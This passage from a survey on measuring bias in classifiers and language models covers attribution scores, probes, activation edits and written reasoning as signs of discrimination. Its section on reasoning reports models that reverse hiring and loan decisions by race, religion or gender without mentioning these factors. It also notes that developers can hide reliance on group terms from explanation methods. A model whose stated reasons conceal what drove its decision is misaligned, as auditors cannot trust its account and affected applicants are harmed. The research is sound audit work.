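The correlation between reliance and unfairness is above 0.99 within each classifier. But Q has three times the average reliance of P and half the average unfairness, so a developer who chose the classifier with lower average reliance would deploy the more biased one. Pooling the ten predictions gives a correlation of only 0.03.

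If we fit a straight line to each model $m$ separately, its average reliance is

$$\bar E_m=a_m+b_m\,\bar U_m$$

where $\bar U_m$ is its average unfairness. A correlation stays the same when we add a constant to every score or multiply every score by a positive number, so it reveals neither the intercept $a_m$ nor the size of the slope $b_m$. In the example the slope is about 0.5 for P and 2.9 for Q. Average reliance ranks models correctly only if the intercepts and slopes are similar, or if the models differ so much in unfairness that the other differences don't matter.

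Psychologists face the same problem when they study people. *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models* (Donzallaz, Stevenson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of typing. People who type faster make fewer mistakes, but each person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual.

They also describe the opposite error, in which a correlation within people creates a false correlation between people. In simulations of a decision-making task, estimates of two quantities had a correlation of around −0.70 across participants, although the true correlation was zero. The participants did not actually differ, so the correlation came entirely from related errors in each person's two estimates.

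A fairness tester risks this error when testing each classifier on a different sample of comments. If one sample contains unusually many strongly affected comments, the average reliance and average unfairness of the classifier tested on it will both be too high. Equally biased classifiers could then seem to differ on both measures, and the explanation scores would appear to rank them well. Computing the two averages on separate sets of comments avoids this.

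Testers who want a single within-model correlation for several models together can use the method that Bakdash and Marusich (2017) describe in *Repeated Measures Correlation*. It fits lines with a common slope, which amounts to subtracting each model's averages before computing the correlation. For P and Q the result is 0.70, which is lower than 0.99 because the two slopes are so different. This figure still doesn't help testers choose between the classifiers.

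### Putting the scores on one scale

Some differences in scale come from the units. Suppose that blanking out "Muslim" lowers a classifier's log-odds for "toxic" from 3 to 2, and that replacing it with "Christian" has the same effect. The reliance score is 1 in log-odds, and the individual unfairness is 7.2 percentage points in probability. A second classifier that doubles all these log-odds makes the same decisions, but its reliance score is 2. Its individual unfairness is only 1.6 points, because the swap now moves the log-odds from 6 to 4, where the probability is close to 1.

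Xie and Al-Moubayed avoid the problem by not comparing the sizes of scores across models. They computed SHAP values for a logistic regression and a small neural network, and compared only the feature rankings within each. This approach is sensible, but it rules out choosing a model by its average score.

Using probabilities for both measures would fix the log-odds example, but classifiers would still differ in how strongly they react to group terms in general. Suppose that "Muslim" raises one classifier's probability of "toxic" by 12 points and "Christian" raises it by 11, while for another classifier the effects are 5 and 0. With equal numbers of comments about each group, average reliance is 11.5 points for the first classifier and 2.5 for the second, but individual unfairness is 1 and 5. Ranking by reliance would wrongly make the first classifier look less fair, even though the scores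 are accurate and share the same units.

Shapley values allow one exact comparison between models. They are linear, which means that a word's score for the difference between two outputs equals the difference between its scores for each output. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026), a study of financial text, uses this property to explain why a classifier scores one class above another. The property also applies to the outputs of two classifiers, provided they use the same text, baseline and units. If "Muslim" has a Shapley value of 12 points in one classifier and 5 in the other, it contributes 7 points to the gap between their outputs for that comment. This difference does not show which classifier treats the groups more equally.

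Another option is to rescale the scores. *SMACE* (2021), a method for explaining decisions that combine several models, divides each feature's contribution by the sum of all contributions in the same model. This makes sense when one model predicts a customer's risk of leaving and another predicts the customer's monetary value. In a fairness comparison, however, it can hide how large a word's effect is. If "Muslim" adds 2 points in one classifier and no other word has an effect, its share is 100%. If it adds 20 points in another classifier and the other words add 60, its share is only 25%, although its effect is ten times as large.

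### Mixed evidence from tabular data

In some collections of models, the features a model uses are related to how fair it is. *Visual Model Selection using Feature Importance Clusters in Fairness-Performance Similarity Optimized Space* (2025) sorts models into clusters by the features they use. Models in the fairest cluster relied mainly on economic features such as capital gains, education and hours worked. Models in two clusters that balanced fairness and accuracy more evenly relied mainly on marital status and family relationship. The method may account for some of this relationship, because it looks for clusters in a space tuned to reflect similarity in fairness and performance.

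*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that explanations can help developers choose among models in a Rashomon set, a group of models that perform about equally well. Its method for evaluating explanations, AXE, can detect when a model uses a protected attribute. A developer could use this to exclude such models, but not to rank the remaining ones by how unfair they are.

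Across 20 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same predictions. In 77% of pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed. The figure was 99.5% for 200 cases on which logistic regression agreed with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. An audit could therefore flag sex as important in only one of two models that make the same predictions.

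Two models can make the same prediction for a woman but different predictions if her recorded sex is changed. In that case, their explanations should differ, so a difference between explanations does not necessarily mean that either is misleading. Changing the recorded sex and rerunning both models would show whether their predictions differ.

### Choosing among debiased classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested model selection directly, using seven versions of each smaller network (the default and six debiased ones) and four ways of prompting each larger language model. For each version or prompting method, they used a validation set of 500 comments for race or gender, or 200 for religion, to compute average absolute reliance. They then compared the ranking by reliance with the ranking by average individual unfairness on the test set.

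The baseline was average individual unfairness on the validation set. Measuring this requires swaps but no explanation method. The test was repeated with six random validation sets for the smaller networks and three for the language models. The table gives the test-set unfairness of the BERT versions on Civil Comments, in percentage points.

| BERT version | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
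| Default | 3.17 | 0.66 | 1.27 |
| Equal numbers of examples per group | 3.79 | 0.42 | 2.01 |
| Equal numbers per group and label | 4.43 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| CDA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Dropout | 3.43 | 0.52 | 1.51 |
| Attention entropy | 2.95 | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| Causal debias | 3.83 | 0.48 | 2.10 |

Some explanation methods occasionally ranked the versions well. The L2 norm of the gradient did so for race and religion on BERT, and occlusion did so for gender and religion on Qwen3-4B. But no explanation method consistently matched the baseline, which had a perfect rank correlation on the language models. Results on the other models and on Jigsaw were similar.

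Wang and colleagues also used reciprocal rank to measure how well each method picks out the fairest version. A method scores 1 if it ranks the fairest version first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The baseline always had the highest average. A random order would average 0.37 for BERT, which has seven versions, and 0.52 for Qwen3-4B, which has four, so a score of 0.5 is above chance for BERT but slightly below it for Qwen3-4B.

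The reciprocal rank does not measure how much unfairness a wrong choice adds. Choosing the attention entropy version over CDA would add 2.45 points of unfairness for race, while choosing causal debias over the fairest version would add only 0.06 for gender. A tester should therefore also report how much more unfair the chosen version is than the fairest one.

The table also shows how much the scale would have to differ between versions to cause a mistake. If reliance were exactly proportional to unfairness within each version, CDA would still have the lowest average for race unless its scores were inflated almost sixfold. For gender, a slope 15% higher in the fairest version than in causal debias would reverse their order.

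Wang and colleagues suggest that explanations fail here because debiasing can change attribution scores along with the model's behaviour. This remains a hypothesis, since they do not report slopes or intercepts for each version, but two of their debiasing methods show how it could happen. One of them, attention entropy, trains a network to spread its attention over more words, which would tend to lower the attention score of a group term whether or not the classifier became fairer. For race, the version trained this way was only slightly less unfair than the default.

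For the language models, all four versions share the same weights and differ only in the prompt. One prompt for race includes four example comments, one toxic and one harmless for each group. These examples give the model more text to attend to, which alone could lower the attention score of a word in the test comment.

The baseline is a demanding standard because it uses the same measure as the test, on different comments. It is still the right standard for a developer who can run the swaps, which are usually quicker than explanations.

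Wang and colleagues acknowledge that another summary of the scores might work better. For occlusion, comparing the scores of the original and swapped comments would certainly work better, but only because this comparison gives individual unfairness itself.

### How little four models can show

Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a method with no relation to unfairness would have a 4% chance of ranking them perfectly and a 17% chance of reaching a rank correlation of at least 0.8. If the 15 explanation methods were independent, the chance that at least one ranked the models perfectly by luck would be about 47%. The methods are not independent, since many are variants of one another, but an occasional high correlation on Qwen3-4B is still weak evidence for the method that achieved it.

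Repeating the test with three validation sets shows whether the order is stable across samples of comments, but it does not solve this problem, because the same four prompting variants appear each time. Testing whether the relationship between reliance and unfairness holds for models in general requires more models.

Seven models give only slightly better evidence than a smaller set. With seven, the rank correlation between explanation scores and a fairness measure has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, and an observed value of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.95. A low correlation on one set of seven is also weak evidence that the explanation method cannot rank models by fairness.

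Wang and colleagues' finding is stronger than any one of these correlations because they looked for a method that worked across 42 settings, covering seven sets of versions, three kinds of bias and two datasets. No method matched the baseline in all of them. The settings are not independent tests, since they share comments and underlying networks, but a reliable method should still have done better.

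The test data also leave the order of some models uncertain. For race, two BERT versions differ by only 0.04 points. If individual unfairness has a standard deviation of 4 points, an average over 4,000 comments has a standard error of 0.06. Testing both versions on the same comments makes the estimate of their difference more precise, but a method should not lose much credit for reversing the order of two versions this close together.

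### When fairness does not predict itself

Wang and colleagues also tried to predict group disparities. They predicted the disparity in accuracy from the difference in average reliance between groups. For disparities in false positives and false negatives, they calculated that difference separately for comments the model labelled toxic and those it labelled harmless. None of these measures ranked the models better than chance.

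The disparities measured on the validation set predicted the models' order on the test set no better than the explanation scores did. A disparity measured on one sample of comments could not predict the same disparity on another, so the failure of the explanation scores is not evidence against them. Even a perfect measure of each model's true disparity might have failed to reproduce the test-set order.

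Sampling error is a likely cause. For race, the accuracy disparities of the seven BERT versions ranged from 0 to 3.10 percentage points on the test set. If a validation set has 250 comments about each group and the classifier is right 78% of the time, the difference in accuracy between the groups has a standard error of 3.7 points, more than the whole range.

All versions process the same comments, which removes some of this error. But if one version is right and another is wrong on 10% of comments, the difference between their disparities would still have a standard error of about 2.8 points. Individual unfairness is much less noisy because the swap compares each comment with a copy of itself, so differences in topic and wording between the groups' comments do not affect it.

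There are other reasons to doubt that reliance scores can predict group disparities, chiefly that the scores miss proxies and do not use the true labels, but this experiment does not add to them. A proper test would need more comments or models that differ more from one another. Researchers should first check that disparity on one half of the data predicts disparity on the other.

### Explanation quality and fairness in court cases

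Researchers sometimes compare models by the quality of their explanations rather than by how much they rely on group terms. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested whether a debiasing method changed both fairness and faithfulness. They trained LegalBERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involved.

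Their method draws on a theory that people stereotype groups along two dimensions, warmth and competence. During training, it adds a penalty that pushes apart the model's internal representations of opposites such as "friendly" and "hostile". They trained models with and without the penalty from five random seeds, and the table gives the averages.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
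|---|---|---|
| Gap in positive predictions, gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Gap in positive predictions, ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| SHAP sufficiency, top 1% of tokens | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| SHAP sufficiency, top 5% of tokens | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| SHAP sufficiency, top 10% of tokens | 0.128 | 0.180 |

Neither gap changed by anywhere near 0.05, the improvement the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. Sufficiency got worse (higher) in all five seeds. The same pattern appeared when they paired the words at random, so it did not depend on warmth or competence. A separate penalty on pairs such as "man" and "woman" did not reduce the gender gap either.

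El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that explanation quality cannot replace a measurement of fairness, at least in this setting. An auditor who saw only the sufficiency scores would have known that the models had changed in some way, but not that the gaps had stayed the same.

This is only indirect evidence about reliance scores. An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a biased model. The study neither compared how much the models relied on group terms nor measured individual unfairness. El Kacemi and colleagues point out that it also cannot show how explanations behave when fairness improves, because none of the methods improved fairness.

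A more basic problem with the gender result is that it cannot show whether the model treats men and women differently. A document counts as belonging to the protected group if it contains any of 40 gendered words, and the list includes "he" and "man" as well as "she" and "woman", so the comparison is between 931 documents that contain a gendered word and 69 that do not. The ethnicity comparison, with 136 documents in one group and 864 in the other, is more informative, though it also relies on keywords.

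The sufficiency scores are also hard to interpret. Without the penalty, keeping about 51 of the 512 tokens brought the prediction hardly any closer to the original than keeping five. The scores may mainly reflect how the model responds to a document that is almost entirely blanked out, and the penalty could have changed that response without making the explanations worse. A comparison with the same number of randomly chosen tokens would show whether the top-ranked ones matter. The effect was less consistent on other networks, appearing in two of three RoBERTa runs and averaging close to zero for ordinary BERT.

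### An earlier study of biographies and court cases

*On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis, 2023) had already found little connection between explanation quality and fairness. The researchers trained RoBERTa models to predict medical occupations from biographies and violations from court cases, using five methods meant to improve fairness and three meant to improve explanations. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity. For biographies, they compared men and women, and for court cases, they compared cases against Eastern European states with cases against other states.

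Brandl and colleagues found that improving either fairness or explanations did not improve the other, and they describe the two as independent. That is a strong claim to base on so few models. By their figures, the rank correlation between a smaller gap and better sufficiency is 0.35 across the default biography model and the five fairness methods. It is −0.30 for court cases, where one of the fairness methods did not apply. Neither correlation can be distinguished from zero or from a fairly strong relationship.

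One of their methods bears more directly on reliance because it replaces gendered pronouns and titles with neutral ones and all names with a placeholder, leaving the model almost no gendered words to rely on. On the ordinary biographies, this model had the largest gap between men and women, 4.2 points, compared with 2.0 for the default model. A developer who chose the model that relied least on gendered words would therefore have ended up with the largest gap.

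The result was the opposite when the data had an extreme planted bias, with every nurse and psychologist in the training set a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician a man. Removing gendered words reduced the gap from 11.3 points to 0.4. The other three fairness methods still gave those words high attribution scores, and none of them identified any male nurses. Reliance on group terms can therefore distinguish fairer models from less fair ones when such a term causes most of the unfairness, as it did here. In the ordinary biographies, the remaining gap must have come from something else.

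### Penalising reliance during training

Developers can also use explanation scores to change a model. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{debias}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ penalises wrong predictions, $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average reliance on the group terms in a comment, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They tried five strengths for each explanation method and chose among them by a combination of accuracy and fairness on validation data. The choice therefore still depended on measuring fairness directly.

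The penalty consistently reduced disparities in false negatives. It also reduced individual unfairness for race, the accuracy disparity for gender, and all the group disparities for religion. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, and for gender it rose with one of the gradient penalties. In earlier research, similar penalties sometimes harmed both accuracy and fairness. Wang and colleagues attribute their better results to choosing the penalty's strength based on both fairness and accuracy.

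The gains did not extend to every measure. The table gives results, in percentage points, for race on BERT with a penalty on Integrated Gradients scores. The researchers chose the penalty strength separately for the measure in each row.

| Measure of unfairness | Default | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity in accuracy | 1.63 | 3.34 | 3.42 |
| Disparity in false positives | 1.04 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
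| Disparity in false negatives | 8.85 | 2.14 | 3.42 |
| Average individual unfairness | 3.64 | 2.98 | 2.90 |

The large fall in false-negative disparity came with increases in the other two. Accuracy fell from 78.97% to between 77.71% and 78.55%. Individual unfairness fell by about a fifth, much less than with CDA, although combining the two approaches can work better than either alone. Individual unfairness was 2.76 points with a penalty on the L2 norm of input × gradient, 0.55 with CDA alone, and 0.21 with both.

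### Finding bias after the penalty

Penalising an explanation score during training makes that score a poor way to compare models, because training lowers it directly, whether or not the model becomes fairer. The size of this problem depends on the explanation method. A network can give "Muslim" less attention and still use the word, for instance through neighbouring words whose representations include its meaning. Occlusion scores are harder to lower without reducing the network's use of the word, because they measure the actual change in the output when the word is removed.

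For two groups, a simple inequality connects occlusion to the swap. If $r_g$ and $r_{g'}$ are the occlusion scores of the two groups' terms in the same sentence, then

$$IU(x)=|r_g-r_{g'}|\le|r_g|+|r_{g'}|$$

If occluding each term changes the probability by at most 1 percentage point, swapping one for the other changes it by at most 2. Low occlusion scores for both terms therefore limit individual unfairness, but low attention weights do not. Establishing this limit requires scoring the comments with the swapped term as well as the originals.

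The results after training fit this account. In Wang and colleagues' penalised models, occlusion and most L2 scores still tracked unfairness, while attention lost much of its correlation with it. Integrated Gradients, including its L2 version, also tracked unfairness less well when the penalty used gradients.

The correlations for the mean versions of the gradient and DeepLift also changed little, but they were only 0.06 on the default model, so even losing them entirely would have been a small change. A tester should check the correlation after retraining as well as how much it changed.

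These results concern the ranking of predictions within each penalised model. Average reliance is still not a safe way to choose between penalised models, because each penalty can change the scale of the scores differently. Developers can also hide a model's reliance on group terms from explanation methods, so a low score alone is not enough to show that a model is fair.

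## Probes, internal features and written reasons as signs of bias

Attribution scores can miss bias, so auditors also examine the model's internal representations, read the reasons it writes for its answers, or ask another language model to judge its predictions. Each of these signals may not match measured discrimination, and the likely cause of the mismatch differs from one signal to the next.

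### Information that a model has but does not use

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a text, such as the group it mentions, from a model's activations (the numbers the model's layers compute while processing the text). If the probe predicts the group accurately for new texts, the activations contain information about the group, but the model may not use that information when it answers.

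Suppose a layer represents each comment with two numbers. The first, $h_1$, is 1 for comments about Muslims and −1 for comments about Christians, and the second, $h_2$, measures how insulting the comment is. If the classifier's log-odds for "toxic" are $2h_2$, swapping the group doesn't change them, but if they are $2h_2+0.5h_1$, the swap changes them by 1. A probe would identify the group perfectly in both cases.

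When a comment names a group, probes are likely to detect that group in almost any capable model. Probe accuracy then hardly varies between models, so it cannot correlate strongly with unfairness, which may vary a lot.

A model can also use information that a probe reads poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in the middle layers of image models that count objects. The activations for the objects influenced the answer there, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but the activations no longer affected the answer. The network had apparently stopped passing information from those positions to the part that produces the output.

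*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) looked for a similar gap in how a language model represents demographic groups. For all six types of group studied, a probe's predictions were 22% to 30% closer to real survey answers than the model's own answers were. But how accurately the model represented a type of group did not predict how strongly that representation affected its output. With only six types to compare, the study could have missed a fairly strong relationship.

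### Bias in embeddings and bias in the task

Researchers asked a similar question about older systems, which gave each word a fixed embedding. They call bias measured in the embeddings *intrinsic* and bias measured in a task *extrinsic*. The usual intrinsic measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares how close words are. With $A$ for a list of career words and $B$ for a list of family words, a word $w$ gets the score

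$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

WEAT then compares the scores of male and female words. If "he" scores 0.10 and "she" scores −0.10, the embeddings associate men with careers and women with family.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts bias in detecting hate speech and in working out whom a pronoun refers to. They made embeddings more or less biased, trained a new system on each version and measured how much its precision and recall differed between groups. Across hundreds of systems in English and Spanish, WEAT scores had no consistent relationship with these differences. The clearest positive correlation was in the pronoun task with word2vec embeddings, but there was none with fastText, the other embedding method.

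Some of the null results come from pooling opposite trends. For recall in English hate speech detection, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with bias when the researchers altered finished embeddings, and a moderate negative one when they altered the training text. Pooling the two sets of results made the measures look unrelated.

Part of the disagreement also came from measuring different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists drawn from the tasks. The correlations for pronouns became moderate to high, but those for hate speech stayed close to zero. Even for pronouns, a WEAT score of zero corresponded to an F1 gap of about 0.1.

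Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, found similarly weak agreement across 19 language models, including BERT and GPT-2. One of their intrinsic measures extends WEAT to models in which a word's embedding depends on its context. This measure originally used pleasant and unpleasant words, and they tried replacing these with toxic and non-toxic ones. The table shows the measure's correlation with bias in three toxicity tests before and after the change.

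| Test | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| HateXplain posts | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Text the models generated | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |

Eight of the nine correlations rose, which suggests that the mismatch in word lists had lowered them. Most are still too imprecise to interpret alone. With 19 models, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level. The tests on generated text used only 12 models, so the threshold is about 0.58.

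Probes have sometimes predicted bias in a task better than WEAT. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) measured how easily a probe could extract gender from a model's activations, and found that this correlated well with many measures of bias in the task. But *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that the correlation disappeared when the probe used a different dataset from the task ($r^2=0.025$). A tester should run the probe on the texts the model will actually classify, and not expect the result to hold for other texts.

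### Surnames and decisions in large language models

Evidence about large language models is mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites research that found weak links between intrinsic and task bias when developers retrained a model for the task, and stronger links when they only prompted it. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used matching measures for the two kinds of bias and found that bias in the original model can carry over to the task. This is plausible because prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged.

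*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) directly compared models' associations with their decisions, using Chilean surnames that suggest an elite background. In the association test, each model divided 100 points of probability among possible universities or types of school for a person with a given surname. In the decision test, each model scored applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. The applications were identical except for the surname. Both tests measure a model's output, so "association" here means the probabilities a model states when asked, not what a probe finds in its activations.

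The table shows how much higher elite surnames scored than common ones.

| Model | Association (points) | Decision (score points) | Decision (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.010 | −0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.536 | 0.031 |
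| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.146 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 |

Gemini associated surnames with status most strongly, but its decisions showed essentially no difference. For five of the eight models, equivalence tests showed that any effect on decisions was smaller than the preset margin of 0.10 standard deviations. This is good evidence that a model can associate a surname with status without acting on it, at least in these tasks.

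The correlation across models is much weaker evidence. It was 0.20 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.59 to 0.79), and it depends on the units, because recalculating it with the standardised effects in the last column gives −0.19. The decisions also hardly differed by surname, so range restriction alone could explain a low correlation.

Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants lower when their names were included, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. An auditor who compared only applications with elite surnames and applications with no name would have wrongly concluded that the model was biased against the elite.

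Weak awareness of a group is not evidence of fairness either. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) tested whether a model matched negative words with "black" or "white", where an unbiased model would choose each half of the time. The original model chose "black" 64.1% of the time. After alignment training, which is meant to make a model safer, this rose to 91.4%. The aligned model seemed to read the two words as colours rather than races. When the prompts used names that suggest race, the rate of bias was only 38.5%.

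### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

Probes and associations only show that two things occur together. If a model rejects more applicants whose activations strongly indicate a particular race, the cause could be something else those résumés have in common. An intervention is stronger evidence because it edits the activations and keeps the résumé and prompt the same, so any change in the decision comes from the edit.

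In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this for four open models, including Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B. The models read real résumés under names that suggested a race and gender, and decided whom to interview. The outcome measure was the difference in interview rates between groups.

All the prompts included an instruction not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the racial gap was under 2 percentage points. Larger gaps appeared when the researchers added realistic details such as a company's name, location and culture, and Mistral's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. The bias consistently favoured Black and female candidates. The names gave the models much the same information about race under both kinds of prompt, so an auditor could hardly have used a probe that detected race to predict which prompt would lead to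 discrimination.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks averaged each layer's activations for texts about each group in a separate, artificial dataset. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction $u$ that represents race, and they did the same for gender. They then moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ between the groups along that direction:

$$v'=v-\big(\langle v,u\rangle-b\big)\,u$$

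For example, if activations along the race direction average 2 for texts with White-sounding names and 1 for texts with Black-sounding names, the edit sets every activation's value along that direction to the midpoint, 1.5. The direction then no longer distinguishes the groups.

The edit usually brought the gaps below 1 point and always below 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group of a historically Black or mostly White college. Colleges also differ in prestige, so the gap alone would not have shown that race was the reason. But an edit derived from other texts about race greatly reduced the gap, which makes race the likelier explanation.

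An edit can also close a gap by damaging the model, but Karvonen and Marks found little sign of this. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and average acceptance rates in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points. But a cruder edit, which set the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Moving the activations by the same amount in random directions, as a control, would show how much of the improvement is specific to race.

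### A race feature that also responds to cocaine

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for information about race in two smaller Gemma-2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, each intended to have a clear meaning. They trained a probe to predict whether a patient was Black or white from the features active in hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mention race.

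The most predictive feature responded to "African American" and alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It also responded to mentions of cocaine, prison, gunshot wounds and fights with the police. An attribution score for a word like "incarceration" would not have revealed this link to race.

Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened the feature while the models judged whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening features for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger.

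This proves that the feature affects the answer, but not that race does. A feature that also stands for gunshot wounds and fights could directly make a patient seem violent. The size of the effect also doesn't estimate what an ordinary mention of race would do, because Ahsan and Wallace chose how much to strengthen the feature by looking for many "yes" answers in fluent text.

Switching the feature off had a clear effect in a simple task. The models wrote short descriptions of typical patients with a given condition, and the table shows the percentage of those patients who were Black.

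| Condition | No intervention | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

In more realistic tasks, the models read a patient's history and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions or should receive pain medication. When Ahsan and Wallace changed only the stated race, the log-odds of "yes" shifted by 0.15 to 0.51. The largest shift would move a probability from 50% to 62%.

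They then switched off all the features they had identified as related to race, seven in one model and nine in the other. The racial gap stayed the same in three of the five tests. In the other two, it shrank by 0.05 for fibroids, about a tenth of the original gap, and by 0.03 for hypertension, about a sixth. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests, although it overcorrected in the cocaine test.

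### When an edit changes nothing

Changing the stated race had already changed the models' answers, so race did affect them even though the edits failed. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks, race may be spread over many features and mixed with medical information, in which case switching off a few features would leave most of the effect in place. They also tried editing five layers at once, which did not help.

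Karvonen and Marks may have succeeded because their direction combined everything that differed on average between the groups, and because they edited every layer. They also studied larger models and a different task, so the two papers don't show which method is better.

A failed edit is easier to interpret when researchers know that the model uses the information. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studied such a case, a person's year of birth in Llama-2-7B, for which earlier work had found a direction that changes the model's answer. If a probe's direction fails to change the answer there, the probe must have found the wrong direction. Swapping the group in the input can provide a similar check for bias. If the swap changes the output but editing a feature does not, the feature is incomplete or wrong. If neither changes the output, there may be no bias.

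Editing the features that a probe relies on most is not always the best way to change a model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analysed the features behind a probe that detects whether a language model is processing a true statement. Switching off features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as switching off the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction.

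### Reasons that leave out the bias

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is the easiest evidence to read, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, as Turpin and colleagues argued in 2023. In an extreme case, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the race feature and found that none of the reasoning about belligerence mentioned race, although the same outputs usually stated the patient's race because the prompt asked for it.

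Karvonen and Marks found the same in hiring. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the name suggested a different race or gender, and it never mentioned either as a factor in its reasoning. If those 63 are typical, it probably mentions race or gender as a factor in fewer than about 5% of such reversals. An auditor who relied on that reasoning would have missed almost all of the bias.

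*Biases in the Blind Spot* automates the search for biases that models act on but do not mention. A language model reads sample applications, suggests factors that might matter, and writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor. A factor counts as an unmentioned bias if changing it moves more decisions in one direction than in the other, by more than chance would explain, and if the model being tested cites it as a reason no more than 30% of the time among the applications whose decision changed.

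The study tested seven models released in 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The search also found factors that an auditor working from a list of group terms would have missed. For example, two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written in a formal tone.

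Mentioning a group is not evidence of bias. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in only 6%. But Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to say it was irrelevant to the loan. A keyword search would have counted those remarks as evidence of bias and missed several racial biases in hiring that GPT-4.1 had but didn't mention.

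The search misses some biases. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the search found the bias in 85% of cases. It missed the rest because the language model that checked the reasoning wrongly counted ordinary financial terms as mentions of the bias. The search also drops any bias that a model mentions in its reasoning, so a short list of findings does not mean that the model is fair.

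### Biased reasons and wrong answers

In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) correlated bias in language models' reasoning with bias in their answers. Five small models answered multiple-choice questions designed to elicit stereotypes, and a larger model labelled their reasoning as biased or not. The correlations ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56 for age, nationality and economic status, and stayed below 0.6 for all 11 types of bias. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that biased answers do not always come with biased reasoning.

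The conclusion may be right, but these correlations support it only weakly. The study counted every wrong answer as biased, including those that went against the stereotype. The correlation between these yes/no labels also has a ceiling. If 30% of answers were wrong and 10% of the reasoning was biased, the correlation could not exceed 0.51, even if every piece of biased reasoning led to a wrong answer. The labels came from a language model and probably contain errors, which would lower the correlation further.

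In a more informative part of the same study, the researchers gave each model biased reasoning it had written itself. This made the models' answers worse, and unbiased reasoning generally improved them. So the written reasons influence the answer, even if they leave out some of what caused it.

### Language models as judges

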